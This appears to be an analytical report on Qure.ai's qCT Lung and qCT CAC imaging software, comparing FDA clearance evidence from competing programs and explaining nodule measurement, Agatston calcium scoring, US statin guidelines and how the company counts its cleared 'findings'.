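Some competitors have disclosed parts of their designs. Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which the FDA cleared in May 2026, uses a convolutional network to detect nodules and outlines each one, according to Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*. Its outlines had a Dice score of 0.81, meaning that two outlines of equal size would share 81% of their volume. Optellum's software feeds a three-dimensional crop of the scan, centred on the nodule, to a group of convolutional networks trained to separate malignant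 nodules from benign ones. RevealDx's RevealAI-Lung instead calculates thousands of image features and uses machine learning to relate them to confirmed diagnoses. The FDA summary for RevealAI-Lung describes both its own method and Optellum's.

Qure.ai's own design is mostly unknown. The company calls qCT LN Quant a deep-learning program, but its summary does not name the type of network. For qCT Lung, the trade reports do not mention the network, the training scans, the cut-off for showing a nodule, or the required slice thickness. They also do not state whether the software accepts scans made with contrast dye or matches nodules between an old scan and a new one.

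### Whether "diagnosis" means diagnosing cancer

qCT Lung probably can't determine whether a nodule is cancer, though a patient could easily think so from Hall's statement that the FDA cleared it "for detection and diagnosis". Both trade reports list the features that qCT Lung describes, but neither mentions a cancer risk score, which Qure.ai would have had good reason to advertise if the software produced one.

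The word comes from the FDA's category of computer-aided diagnosis, in which the software characterizes a suspicious area and the clinician still makes the diagnosis. A program that reports "part-solid, spiculated, 12 mm" could fit that category without estimating the chance of cancer. The indications for use, once public, should show what qCT Lung does.

RevealAI-Lung is an example of a program that gives a cancer score. The radiologist clicks on a nodule, and the software returns a number from 0 to 1, along with a chart of how many benign and malignant nodules in a reference database had similar scores. The FDA cleared it in January 2026 for nodules of 6 to 15 mm that doctors find by chance in adults, but not for screening. A nodule that scores 0.6 resembles known cancers more than one that scores 0.3, but the score is not a probability, so 0.6 doesn't mean that the patient has a 60% chance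 of cancer.

RevealDx built the database from the National Lung Screening Trial, whose participants were heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 when they joined, but the clearance covers adults aged 18 and over and excludes screening. This mismatch is a reasonable concern, which RevealDx partly addressed by testing the software on 675 other patients in the US, Canada and the UK whose nodules were found by chance. The AUC was above 0.8 in each of the three groups.

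Qure.ai has used similar language before, in *Qure.ai launches FDA-cleared AI solution for advanced lung nodule quantification*, which says that qCT LN Quant generates "Brock malignancy risk scores". That is accurate, but the network supplies only the diameter. The score comes from the 2013 formula, and a doctor could get the same result from an online calculator. Qure.ai's summary for the FDA also states that the device "is not intended for clinical diagnosis of any disease".

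### The accuracy of competing programs

Among these competitors, eyonis LCS from the French company Median Technologies is the closest match to qCT Lung. It also combines detection with diagnosis and covers nodules of 4 to 30 mm. It scores each nodule's risk of cancer from 1 to 10, which qCT Lung does not do, as far as the trade reports show. It is for people eligible for lung cancer screening and excludes pure ground-glass nodules.

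The table gives the main results from the FDA summaries. The last two columns come from reader studies.

| Program | Task | Sensitivity of software alone | False alarms per scan | Readers' AUC without software | Readers' AUC with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eyonis LCS | Finds nodules and scores cancer risk | 80.6% | 0.27 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| Synapse Lung Nodule AI | Finds and measures nodules | 78.3% | 0.76 | 0.768 | 0.835 |
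| RevealAI-Lung | Scores nodules the user selects | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.538 | 0.719 |
| Optellum | Scores nodules the user selects | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.819 | 0.888 |

eyonis LCS appears to raise about a third as many false alarms as Fujifilm's program, but these figures can't be used to rank the products because the two companies counted different things. Median tested whether its software flagged cancers, so a real but harmless nodule could count as a false alarm. Fujifilm tested whether its software found nodules of any kind, and the program's indications rule out using it to tell benign nodules from malignant ones. At Fujifilm's rate, a radiologist who read 30 chest CTs in a day would have to dismiss about 23 false marks. Even so, readers in Fujifilm's study finished about 46 seconds faster per scan with the software.

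RevealAI-Lung has the largest gain in the table, and Imaging Technology News' *RevealDx Gets FDA Clearance for RevealAI-Lung* (2026) repeats the company's claim of "unprecedented improvement in AUC delta". Much of that gain reflects how RevealDx designed the test. Ten radiologists judged 108 cases in which the company had matched each cancer with a benign nodule of about the same size (the malignant nodules averaged 9.2 mm and the benign ones 9.1 mm). This removed size, the clue doctors rely on most, and without the software the radiologists did little better than chance. Every reader improved with the software, so it clearly picks up something besides size. But their AUC with it was 0.719, still below the 0.819 of Optellum's unassisted readers, because RevealDx's test was much harder.

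The reader study for eyonis LCS had 16 radiologists and 480 patients. With the software, sensitivity barely changed, from 92.5% to 93.75%, a difference that could easily be chance. Specificity rose from 49.5% to 53.6%, so the software's main benefit in this test was preventing some false alarms. The radiologists also agreed with one another more often when they used it.

Median advertises much higher figures than those in the FDA summary. In an announcement of a distribution deal, Median Technologies (2026) gave the software's sensitivity as 93.3% and its specificity as 92.4%. The FDA summary gives 84.5% and 80.25% per patient, from a test on 1,147 people, 342 of whom had cancer. Median deliberately included many cancers and difficult nodules in that test, but says it calculated the advertised figures for a "lung cancer screening reference population". Many people in a screening population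 have no nodules or only tiny ones and are easy to classify, so some rise in specificity is expected. The higher figures may be realistic for screening, but the announcement doesn't show how Median derived them.

The same announcement gives a negative predictive value of 99.9%, meaning that 999 of every 1,000 people the software does not flag are free of lung cancer. A high value is easy to reach when few of the people screened have the disease. If 1% have it, a program that never flags anyone has a negative predictive value of 99%. At that rate, eyonis LCS would still reach 99.8% with the lower figures from the FDA summary, and only about 11% of the people it flagged would have cancer even with the advertised figures.

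If the clearance covers computer-aided detection, as Pennic reports, Qure.ai must have given the FDA comparable evidence for qCT Lung, because makers of such software have to show that it helps readers. The most useful figures would be sensitivity by nodule size, false alarms per scan, and the accuracy of the texture and spiculation labels. A hospital considering the product can ask the company for them now.

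### How accurately qCT LN Quant measures nodules

Qure.ai has published measurement results for its earlier program. Three radiologists independently outlined 216 solid nodules on 118 scans from 104 patients, and the company compared the software's measurements with theirs. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the reference measurement.

| Measurement | Median error | 95% confidence interval |
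|---|---|---|
| Long diameter | 11.1% | 9.5% to 12.5% |
| Short diameter | 14.3% | 14.0% to 16.7% |
| Volume | 20.7% | 17.3% to 22.4% |

The diameter errors are similar to those of NinesMeasure, one of the two predicates, which were 11.3% and 13.1%. Rounding may account for part of the errors. To one decimal place, 11.1% and 14.3% are one ninth and one seventh, as would happen if Qure.ai recorded diameters in whole millimetres and the typical error was 1 mm.

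An error of this size can change a patient's care. In the Brock example above, measuring the 8 mm nodule as 8.9 mm would raise the estimated probability of cancer from 5.8% to 7.8%. A 7.5 mm solid nodule would be measured as 8.3 mm, and under Lung-RADS the patient would return in three months instead of six. Radiologists who measure by hand also make errors of about a millimetre, so the problem is not specific to the software.

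The 20.7% volume error is smaller than the 11.1% diameter error when both are expressed in terms of volume. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its diameter, so an 11.1% error in diameter produces a 37% error in volume. Volume is probably more accurate because it uses every voxel in the nodule, so small mistakes at different places on the edge tend to offset each other, whereas a diameter depends on only two edge points in one slice.

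These results may not carry over to qCT Lung. The test covered solid nodules, and the FDA cleared qCT LN Quant only for those of 6 mm or more. qCT Lung covers nodules down to 4 mm, where misplacing the edge by the same distance causes a larger percentage error. It presumably also handles ground-glass nodules, which have faint edges. Users of qCT LN Quant also help the software by placing two points on the nodule and correcting the outline. However, Qure.ai has had two more years to improve its networks.

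### Doubling time and measurement error

Doctors often judge a nodule by how fast it grows, and this is where volume errors matter most. The usual measure is the volume doubling time, which qCT LN Quant calculates from two scans. If a nodule's volume goes from V1 to V2 in t days, and it grows at a constant percentage rate, then:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(V2 / V1)

Many solid lung cancers double in volume in less than 400 days. In NELSON, a large screening trial in the Netherlands and Belgium, a growing nodule needed further tests if its doubling time was under 400 days.

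A round nodule 8 mm across has a volume of π/6 × 8³, or about 268 mm³. If the nodule does not grow, but the software measures it correctly on the first scan and overestimates its volume by 20.7% (the median error for qCT LN Quant) 90 days later, the second measurement is about 324 mm³. The apparent doubling time is then 90 × 0.693 / 0.188, or about 332 days, so a harmless nodule seems to be growing as fast as many cancers. The apparent change in diameter is only half a millimetre, less than the width of one voxel.

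The opposite mistake can hide a cancer. If the nodule really doubled every 332 days and the software underestimated its second volume by 17%, the nodule would appear unchanged.

There are two common protections against this. NELSON did not count a nodule as growing unless its volume had increased by at least 25%, so the nodule in the example would not have triggered further tests, although a slightly larger error would have. Doctors can also wait longer between scans. If they waited a year instead of 90 days, the same 20.7% error would look like a doubling time of about 1,345 days, which is far less alarming, but a real cancer would have nine more months to grow.

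The example is also somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes an error on only one scan, and software often makes similar mistakes on both. If the program includes part of a vessel touching the nodule each time, both volumes will be too large. When both are too large by the same percentage, the error cancels in V2 / V1 and the doubling time is correct. Similar but unequal errors partly cancel. For a nodule that has not changed, an overestimate of 15% on the first scan and 20.7% on the second would produce an apparent doubling time of about 1,290 days instead of 332.

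Errors are most likely to cancel out when the scans are alike. Thicker slices or a different reconstruction method can blur the nodule's edge and move the outline, so Qure.ai tells users of qCT LN Quant to keep the settings the same on follow-up scans. That can be difficult because patients change hospitals and hospitals replace scanners.

The published 20.7% error was measured against radiologists' outlines, so it doesn't show how much of the error would recur on a second scan. Researchers can find out by scanning patients twice within a few minutes, letting them get off the table in between. Nodules don't grow in that time, so any difference between the two volumes is measurement error. Qure.ai's summary for qCT LN Quant reports no results from such a test.

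## qCT CAC: measuring calcium in the heart's arteries

qCT CAC reports an overall calcium score, a risk group and the amount of calcium in each main coronary artery. Pennic and Hall don't name the formula behind the score. It is almost certainly the Agatston formula, which competing programs use and on which American treatment guidelines rely.

The calcium is part of plaque, the fatty deposits that build up in artery walls over decades. Plaque starts out soft, and some of it later hardens, so the amount of calcium is a rough guide to how much plaque a person has.

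### The Agatston score

Arthur Agatston and colleagues published the formula in 1990. On each slice of the scan, the person or program scoring it looks for spots in the coronary arteries that reach at least 130 Hounsfield units. Each spot's score is its area in square millimetres multiplied by a weight based on the spot's brightest point.

| Peak density (Hounsfield units) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 130 to 199 | 1 |
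| 200 to 299 | 2 |
| 300 to 399 | 3 |
| 400 or more | 4 |

The patient's score is the sum for all spots, on all slices and in all arteries.

Suppose a scan shows two plaques, each on one slice. One covers 20 mm² and peaks at 410 units, so it scores 20 × 4 = 80. The other covers 12 mm² and peaks at 250 units, so it scores 12 × 2 = 24. The total is 104.

The neural network usually finds and outlines the calcium, and ordinary code then applies the formula. Identifying calcium in the coronary arteries is difficult because ribs, heart valves and the aorta can all contain calcium well above 130 units, and the ring around the mitral valve lies close to one of these arteries. Metal is also far above 130 units, so a program could mistake a stent for a large plaque. HealthCCSng, which Zebra Medical Vision developed and Nano-X AI now owns, gives no calcium group if it detects metal that suggests known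 heart disease, according to Innolitics' *HealthCCSng*.

Slice thickness also affects the sum. Suppose a plaque is 6 mm long, covers 10 mm² on every slice and peaks at 250 units. It scores 40 on 3 mm slices, where it appears twice, but would score 120 on 1 mm slices, where it appears six times. Software has to correct for this. ClearRead CT CAC, for example, adjusts its total to match 3 mm slices, according to Innolitics.

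### How US guidelines use the score

Doctors use the score mainly to decide whether a person without known heart disease should take a statin or another cholesterol-lowering drug. The current American advice is in the *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, which Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026) wrote for the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other societies.

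Under the guideline, the doctor first estimates the patient's risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event in the next ten years. The PREVENT equations calculate this risk from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. A risk under 3% is low, 3% to under 5% is borderline, 5% to under 10% is intermediate, and 10% or more is high.

If it is still unclear whether someone at intermediate risk, or a selected person at borderline risk, should take a drug, the 2026 guideline recommends using a calcium score to help decide. This is a class 1 recommendation, the strongest kind, up from a rating of "reasonable" in the 2018 edition. The score often makes the decision clear. EBSCO, a publisher of medical reference databases, reports that up to 40% of people at intermediate risk have a score of zero and 25% have a score of 100 or more.

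The table shows the guideline's recommendations at each level for men aged 40 and over and women aged 45 and over, as given in its pocket version, Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026). LDL is the type of cholesterol that builds up in artery walls. The goals are in milligrams per decilitre.

| Calcium score | Treatment | LDL goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patients at borderline or intermediate risk can reasonably wait and repeat the scan in 3 to 7 years | None |
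| 1 to 99 | Moderate-intensity statin | Below 100 |
| 100 to 299 | Lower LDL by at least half | Below 70 |
| 300 to 999 | Lower LDL by at least half | Below 70; below 55 is also reasonable |
| 1,000 or more | Lower LDL by at least half | Below 55 |

Patients should not put off treatment because of a zero score if they smoke, have very high cholesterol, have diabetes and are over 40, or have a strong family history of early heart disease. A score of 1 to 99 counts as 100 or more if it is at or above the 75th percentile for the patient's age, sex and race. Calcium is rare in young adults, so a score of 60, which is ordinary at 75, would be unusual at 45.

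The guideline also has new advice on calcium found on scans done for other reasons, such as the routine chest CTs on which hospitals would use qCT CAC. It recommends that doctors take this calcium into account whether they find it by eye or with "a validated artificial intelligence–based algorithm". The recommendation doesn't define "validated".

The guideline divides these incidental findings into two categories instead of score ranges. It treats mild calcium like a score of 1 to 99, and it lists a high-intensity statin and an LDL goal below 70 as reasonable for moderate-to-severe calcium. According to Guideline Central, the guideline's flowchart also allows a moderate-intensity statin for the second category. A program that reliably sorts patients into broad groups is therefore useful on routine scans, even if its exact scores are less dependable.

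### The boundaries of qCT CAC's four groups

Neither trade report gives the boundaries between qCT CAC's groups. The product's FDA summary should contain them, but neither that summary nor the one for qCT Lung turned up in web searches. An online list of the company's clearances, *Qure.Ai Technologies*, ends with qXR-Detect in January 2026.

The most likely score ranges are 0, 1 to 99, 100 to 399, and 400 or more. The current HealthCCSng and iCAC, a program from the American company Bunkerhill, both use them. Aidoc's BriefCase-Quantification differs by one point, putting a score of 100 in its low group instead of its medium one, according to Innolitics' *BriefCase-Quantification*.

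If qCT CAC follows this pattern, its groups won't match the guideline's. Patients with scores of 450 and 1,200 would both be in the top group, but the LDL goal is below 70 for the first and below 55 for the second. The third group would also include scores on both sides of the guideline's boundary at 300. A doctor who wants to follow the guideline closely needs the score itself, which qCT CAC reports.

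The first version of HealthCCSng reported only a patient's calcium score group, and the lowest group ran from 0 to 99. Doctors therefore couldn't use it to distinguish a patient with no calcium, for whom waiting might be reasonable, from one with a score of 90, for whom the guideline now recommends treatment.

### Why gated and ungated scores differ

The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) describes the calcium score as a measurement made on gated scans, which are timed to the heartbeat. On an ungated scan, the heart's motion blurs the plaques, and a small change in a plaque's brightness can change the score a lot because the weights assigned to brightness increase in steps.

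In the earlier example, the larger plaque peaked at 410 units. If blur lowers that peak to 390, the plaque's weight drops from 4 to 3 and its score drops from 80 to 60. A 5% drop in the peak therefore lowers the patient's total score by 19%, from 104 to 84, which takes it below 100.

Suppose the patient is a 65-year-old man with a ten-year risk of 7%. If his score is 104, the guideline recommends cutting his LDL by at least half, to below 70. A score of 84 is not unusually high for a man his age, so he would instead get a moderate-intensity statin and an LDL goal below 100.

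Blur also spreads the calcium over a larger area, which can offset the lower peak or raise the score. If the first plaque's peak falls to 390 but its visible area grows from 20 to 26 mm², it scores 78 and the total is 102, almost the same as before. If blur turns a 20 mm² plaque that peaks at 480 into a 24 mm² plaque that peaks at 420, the weight stays at 4 and the plaque's score rises from 80 to 96.

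The most serious errors probably occur at low scores. A deposit of 3 mm² that peaks at 150 units scores 3. If blur lowers its peak to 125, it no longer counts as calcium. A patient with no other deposits would then score zero, and the doctor might decide to wait instead of starting a statin. Thick slices can have the same effect, just as they can hide a small nodule. Correcting the total for slice thickness does not help if the deposit was not counted.

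When a routine chest CT gives a borderline calcium score, the radiologist can look at the calcium directly, the doctor can give more weight to the patient's other risk factors, or the patient can have a gated scan. A gated scan takes time and money and exposes the patient to some radiation, but it makes sense if the result would change the treatment.

### Calcium in each artery

The left main coronary artery is a short trunk that divides into the left anterior descending artery, which runs down the front of the heart, and the left circumflex, which curves around the side. The right coronary artery starts separately. ClearRead CT CAC, which the FDA cleared in December 2024, assigns each calcium deposit to one of these four arteries and calculates an Agatston score for each artery, according to Innolitics. qCT CAC probably does something similar, though the trade reports don't say which arteries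 it covers or whether it gives each one an Agatston score.

If the 80-point plaque in the example is in the left anterior descending artery and the 24-point plaque is in the right coronary artery, the report would show 80 and 24 for those arteries and zero for the other two. A cardiologist would worry more about a patient with all 104 points in the left main artery, because it supplies most of the heart's main pumping chamber and a blockage there can be fatal. Calcium in several arteries also tends to indicate more widespread disease than the same amount in one.

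The guideline bases its treatment goals on the total score, so the per-artery breakdown does not determine which statin a patient gets. The breakdown is also harder to get right, because the software has to identify where the left main ends and its branches begin, and that junction may be blurred on an ungated scan. Assigning a plaque to the wrong artery leaves the total unchanged, so a program can have an accurate total and a poor breakdown. A company has to test the per-artery results separately to show they are accurate.

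### How competing programs did in their clearance tests

The FDA cleared iCAC, BriefCase-Quantification and HealthCCSng under its regulation for CT scanners, 892.1750, rather than the image-processing regulation that covers most quantification software. The makers tested the software without doctors using it and checked how often it put a scan in the correct calcium group.

| Program | Scans | Reference | Agreement required | Agreement achieved |
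|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCAC (cleared April 2023) | 762 pairs from 9 sites | Gated scan of the same patient | 73% | 79.7% |
| BriefCase-Quantification (November 2023) | 433 from 6 US sites | Radiologists | Not disclosed | 87.1% |
| HealthCCSng, second version (August 2024) | 436 from 4 healthcare institutions | Majority of three radiologists | Over 85% | 89.5% |

iCAC has the lowest agreement, but it also had the hardest test. The FDA (2023) published Bunkerhill's summary along with the clearance letter. Each of the 762 pairs consisted of an ungated chest scan and a gated heart scan. The summary doesn't say outright that the gated scan supplied the correct answer, but there would be little reason to collect pairs otherwise. The result therefore includes any error from the blur on the ungated scan.

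Aidoc and Nano-X AI compared their software with radiologists' readings of the ungated scans. If motion has hidden a deposit, both the radiologist and the software will miss it, and that counts as agreement. These tests show whether the software can replace a radiologist's reading of the same scan, but not how close its result is to a gated scan's, which is what matters when a doctor applies a guideline that relies on gated scores.

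An agreement of 79.7% means iCAC put about 155 of the 762 patients in the wrong group. iCAC's summary doesn't show how far off their scores were. Scoring a patient at 95 instead of 105 is a small error that crosses a group boundary, but scoring a patient at zero instead of 150 could lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug. iCAC could have met the 73% pass mark with more than a quarter of patients in the wrong group.

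The other two companies report agreement for each group.

| Group | BriefCase-Quantification | HealthCCSng |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 95.1% | 86.6% |
| Low | 81.3% | 87.7% |
| Medium | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| High | 89.3% | 98.9% |

BriefCase-Quantification did best on patients without calcium, and HealthCCSng did best on patients with a lot of it. The middle groups are harder in principle because patients in them can be placed too high or too low, while patients in the top group can only be placed too low. Aidoc writes that its results met a goal it set in advance but doesn't disclose the goal, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it was.

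Bunkerhill instead reports the positive predictive value for each group, which ranged from 68.1% to 90.1%, against a required 65%. In the worst group, which the summary doesn't identify, nearly a third of the patients the software placed there belonged in a different group. Bunkerhill made sure every group was well represented in the test. In a clinic where most patients have no calcium, a result of zero would therefore be more reliable than in the test, and a high score less reliable.

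Nano-X AI also reports a correlation of 0.959 between its scores and the radiologists'. That is high, but correlation doesn't reflect consistent errors. A program that always reported 80% of the true score would have a perfect correlation of 1, yet it would report a score of 120 as 96 and put the patient in the wrong group.

Bunkerhill obtained a separate clearance for its gated program in September 2024, according to Innolitics. The most informative test of qCT CAC on ungated scans would be a paired one like Bunkerhill's, with a table showing how many patients moved between each pair of groups.

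### The Veterans Affairs study

The largest independent test comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a nationwide hospital system for veterans. Hagopian and colleagues trained a neural network to outline calcium on ungated scans, then calculated Agatston scores from the outlines. They first described the work in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Opportunistic Coronary Calcium Screening* (2024) and published it in a journal in 2025. The scans came from 98 medical centres, so they varied much more in equipment and settings than those in the clearance tests.

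The VA has good reason to want such a program. Its systems hold millions of ungated chest scans but only around 50,000 gated ones, Hagopian told AuntMinnie (*DL algorithm shows promise for opportunistic CAC evaluation on CT*).

The researchers compared the software's scores with gated scores for 795 patients who had both kinds of scan within a year. The software correctly separated zero from non-zero scores in 89.4% of patients, and scores under 100 from scores of 100 or more in 87.3%. It therefore put about 100 patients on the wrong side of the 100 cutoff. Some of those patients' scores may really have changed between scans, but a year is a short time for calcium to build up, so blur or the software probably caused most of the disagreement.

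In the same study, 25.4% of patients with a score of zero died within ten years, compared with 60.2% of those with a score above 400. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based coronary calcium quantification*, rates the evidence as good, the second level on the scale that the news service 2 Minute Medicine uses.

Age explains part of the difference in deaths, since older people have more calcium and are more likely to die of any cause. Even among patients with no calcium, a quarter died within ten years, most likely because many people who need a chest CT are already ill. A zero score is therefore a poor predictor of how long these patients will live, though it is still useful information about their arteries.

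The researchers then ran the software on 8,052 lung cancer screening scans. It gave 3,091 of the patients, or 38.4%, a score above 400. Four cardiologists reviewed images from 531 of these patients and judged that 527 would benefit from cholesterol-lowering treatment. That suggests the software rarely gives a very high score by mistake. It is weaker evidence of how many patients would gain a new treatment, because people who qualify for lung screening are older and have smoked heavily, and many would be candidates for a statin without a scan.

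### Measuring calcium, estimating risk and finding a narrowed artery

Pennic describes qCT CAC's groups as cardiovascular risk groups, which could mislead patients because the software measures calcium. A person's risk also depends on age, blood pressure, smoking and the other factors in the PREVENT equations, so two people with the same score can have very different chances of a heart attack. In its indications for HealthCCSng, Nano-X AI says doctors should not judge a patient's risk from the software's results alone, according to Innolitics.

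A calcium score also does not show whether an artery is narrowed. Calcium sits in the artery wall, which can bulge outwards as plaque grows, leaving the channel open. A patient can have a score of 500 and normal blood flow. Doctors use CT angiography, a scan made with contrast dye, to see the channel.

Other software can then estimate whether a narrowing significantly restricts blood flow. FFR-IQ, for example, estimates fractional flow reserve, the ratio of the blood pressure beyond a narrowing to the pressure before it. A value of 0.80 means the pressure is a fifth lower beyond the narrowing. Hall (2026) reports a sensitivity of 92.2% for FFR-IQ in *FDA Clears AI-Enabled FFR-IQ Software for Estimating Fractional Flow Reserve from CCTA*. FFR-IQ needs a CT angiogram, and qCT CAC could not make the same estimate from an ordinary chest scan.

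A 50-year-old woman who smokes could have soft plaque in one artery but no calcium. Soft plaque is well below 130 units and looks much like the tissue around it on a scan without dye, so qCT CAC would correctly give her a score of zero. That score would not mean her risk is low, and because she smokes, the guideline does not support using it to put off treatment. It also would not rule out a narrowing, because soft plaque can restrict blood flow. Soft plaque can also rupture and cause a heart attack. If she had chest pain, she would need other tests.

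The guideline gives only a weak recommendation for selective use of CT angiography in people who probably have a lot of soft plaque, such as those with HIV, diabetes or an inflammatory disease. Companies are also looking for signs of risk on scans without dye. *New Data Validates FAI-Score Biomarker, Highlights Potential Non-Contrast Cardiac CT Opportunity* (Hodson, 2026) describes an announcement by Caristo Diagnostics, which sells a measure of inflammation in the coronary arteries. The company reported that among people with a calcium score of zero, those with more inflammation had a significantly higher risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. Their risk may still be low, since they were compared with other people whose score was zero.

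Statins can raise the score even as plaque shrinks, because they tend to make plaque denser and the Agatston formula gives dense plaque a higher weight. Suppose a man has a plaque of 20 mm² that peaks at 280 units, for a score of 40. After several years on a statin, it has shrunk to 16 mm² but peaks at 410 units. Its score is now 64, an increase of 60%, even though the plaque is 20% smaller and probably less likely to rupture.

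CT angiography can show improvement that the calcium score does not show. In *CCTA shows evidence of soft coronary plaque regression after lipid-lowering therapy*, Fornell (2026) reports that total plaque volume shrank in 76% of patients who had intensive cholesterol-lowering treatment, and in 90% of those who had a more aggressive version.

If qCT CAC runs automatically on every chest CT, it will score many people who already take statins. A doctor who sees the man's score rise from 40 to 64 could wrongly conclude that his statin isn't working. An LDL blood test is a better check. The score can still be useful if his doctor is unsure how intensively to treat him, since a result of 1,000 or more would support a lower LDL goal. But a score of zero would not be a reason to stop the statin, because the guideline's advice about waiting is for people who have not started treatment.

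## What "more than 40 findings" and "250 sites" count

Qure.ai's total of more than 40 findings comes from at least 11 FDA clearances: nine up to January 2026 and the two it announced in November. The FDA records each clearance but doesn't count findings, so the company decides what counts as a finding. Its totals are higher than a simple count of what its programs report and have grown faster than its product list.

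### Decisions, products, indications, findings and diseases

A 510(k) decision is the FDA's answer to one application. Each decision has its own number, such as K200921 for qER, Qure.ai's first product cleared in the US.

How the company divides its software into products is partly a matter of branding. Five of the nine older clearances are for chest X-ray programs whose names begin with qXR. In *Qure.ai Nets Six New Indications Cleared by the FDA*, the company treats them as one "product suite" but also counts nine products in all. Products also change over time. The qER entry in a federal device database, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE*, is for version 2.0.0.

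An indication is a reviewed use of a product, and one clearance can cover several.

A finding is something the software reports about an image, such as a fracture. Companies can choose what to count as one finding. In a table it prepared for the FDA, Qure.ai listed only one "clinical finding" for qXR-Detect, suspicious regions of interest, but in its publicity it counts six for the same program.

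Fluid around a lung is a finding that can come from several diseases, including heart failure, pneumonia and cancer. One illness or injury can also produce several findings. A bad fall, for example, can cause bleeding inside the skull, skull fractures, mass effect (something pressing on the brain) and midline shift (the brain pushed sideways), all of which qER flags.

### The nine clearances up to January 2026

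The dates below come from *Qure.Ai Technologies*. The last column counts one finding for each separate abnormality, structure or category that a program reports.

| FDA decision | Product | Function | What it reports | Simple count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2020 | qER | Triage, head CT | Bleeding, mass effect, midline shift, skull fracture | 4 |
| 30 July 2021 | qER-Quant | Quantification, head CT | Size of bright areas such as bleeds, size of the fluid spaces, midline shift | 3 |
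| 21 December 2021 | qXR-BT | Quantification, chest X-ray | Position of a breathing tube | 1 |
| 22 August 2023 | qXR-PTX-PE | Triage, chest X-ray | Pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural effusion (fluid around it) | 2 |
| 22 September 2023 | qXR-CTR | Quantification, chest X-ray | Width of the heart relative to the chest | 1 |
| 22 December 2023 | qXR-LN | CADe, chest X-ray | Lung nodules of 6 to 30 mm | 1 |
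| 16 August 2024 | qCT LN Quant | Quantification, chest CT | Size and growth of solid nodules the user selects | 1 |
| 8 September 2025 | qER-CTA | Triage, CT of the head's arteries | Blockage of a large artery | 1 |
| 16 January 2026 | qXR-Detect | CADe, chest X-ray | Suspicious regions in six categories | 6 |

This gives 14 findings for the first eight programs and 20 for all nine. Qure.ai's own totals at those two points were 19 and 26.

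The simple count of 20 includes bleeding, midline shift and lung nodules twice each, because each appears under two programs. Counting them once gives 17.

### How the company's total grew

Qure.ai used to count FDA decisions. Its 2020 announcement of qER, *Qure.ai bags industry's first 4-in-1 FDA clearance for medical imaging AI*, treats the program as one clearance with four parts. A year later, *Qure.ai bags second FDA clearance for brain CT scan AI* called qER-Quant the company's second clearance. More recently, Qure.ai has promoted a larger total.

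| Date | Company's total | Company's word for the unit | Known FDA clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 19 | "Clearance" in the headline, "findings" in the text | 8 |
| February 2026 | 26 | Indications | 9 |
| 23 September 2026 | 36 | Findings | At least 9 |
| 29 November 2026 | 40 | Findings | At least 9 |
| 30 November 2026 | More than 40 | Findings | At least 11 |

The October 2025 headline, *Qure.ai Continues Pace of US Growth With 19th FDA Clearance*, was wrong. The announcement was about qER-CTA, the company's eighth clearance, and 19 is the number of cleared findings given in the text.

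In February 2026 the company switched to "indications" without explaining whether the unit had changed. It announced six new ones, but 19 plus six is 25, not 26. The company's figure of nine products matches the FDA's list, so a missing product can't explain the difference. Qure.ai may have recounted an older program, for example by separately counting the two arteries that qER-CTA checks, the internal carotid and the first segment of the middle cerebral.

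The gap between 14 and 19 in October 2025 is harder to explain. Qure.ai may be counting each measurement made by qCT LN Quant separately. According to Innolitics, the program reports a nodule's volume, doubling time, density and several kinds of diameter. Counting six of these would bring the total to 19, but other ways of splitting up the programs would too, so the match is weak evidence.

### Whether qCT Lung explains the step from 26 to 36

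qCT Lung's clearance covers 10 findings in a single decision, according to Pennic. That is exactly the increase between February and September 2026. It suggests that the FDA had already cleared qCT Lung by 23 September and that Qure.ai had included it in the total of 36. This is an inference, since neither the company nor the FDA has published a breakdown.

The later totals support the reading that the 36 findings included qCT Lung's. If they didn't, adding its ten findings would make 46, and qCT CAC would raise that to at least 47. Qure.ai advertises its total so heavily that it would be unlikely to describe 47 as "more than 40". If the 36 did include qCT Lung, qCT CAC would have to add only five findings to bring the total above 40. Those could be calcium in each of the four main coronary arteries and the overall score.

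If this is right, Qure.ai waited more than two months to announce the clearance, probably to coincide with the RSNA meeting.

The FDA could also have cleared another program since January 2026, the date of the latest entry in the online list of clearances, which may be out of date. Qure.ai may also have recounted its older programs again. If the decision date for qCT Lung turns out to be after 23 September, that would rule this explanation out.

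It is also unclear how a nodule program can have ten findings. The trade reports mention six outputs: detection, texture, spiculation, calcification, volume and diameter. Counting solid, part-solid and ground-glass texture separately would make eight, and adding two more diameter measurements would make ten. Whatever the exact list, all ten seem to concern lung nodules.

That is a much smaller unit than Qure.ai used in 2020, when qER's four findings were four different problems in the head. By the 2020 standard, qCT Lung and qCT CAC would each add one finding, for a total of 22 across all 11 clearances.

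### Hardware, "other" and repeated nodules

qXR-Detect shows how much the total depends on where a company draws its categories. One of the program's six categories is hardware. Marking it can be useful, since a tube in the wrong place is dangerous, but a correctly placed pacemaker is not a sign of new disease. A patient who reads that software has "40 FDA-cleared findings" would probably not expect one of them to be medical equipment.

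Another category is "other", which doesn't specify which abnormalities it covers. It counts as one finding however many kinds of abnormality the software recognizes under that label.

Counting by category can also make the total too low. "Lung" is a single category, though it could include nodules, pneumonia and scarring. In Qure.ai's announcement, the radiologist Amit Gupta says AI could help detect more than 100 potential findings on a chest X-ray. A company that counted each of those separately could report a much higher number for a program like qXR-Detect.

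Imagen's Chest-CAD, the predicate for Qure.ai's device, divides the same kind of image into different categories. Qure.ai groups the heart with the centre of the chest, while Imagen gives it a separate category. Separating the two would have raised Qure.ai's total by one without improving the software. Qure.ai's comparison table lists seven categories for Chest-CAD, but Imagen's own summary adds soft tissue, for a total of eight.

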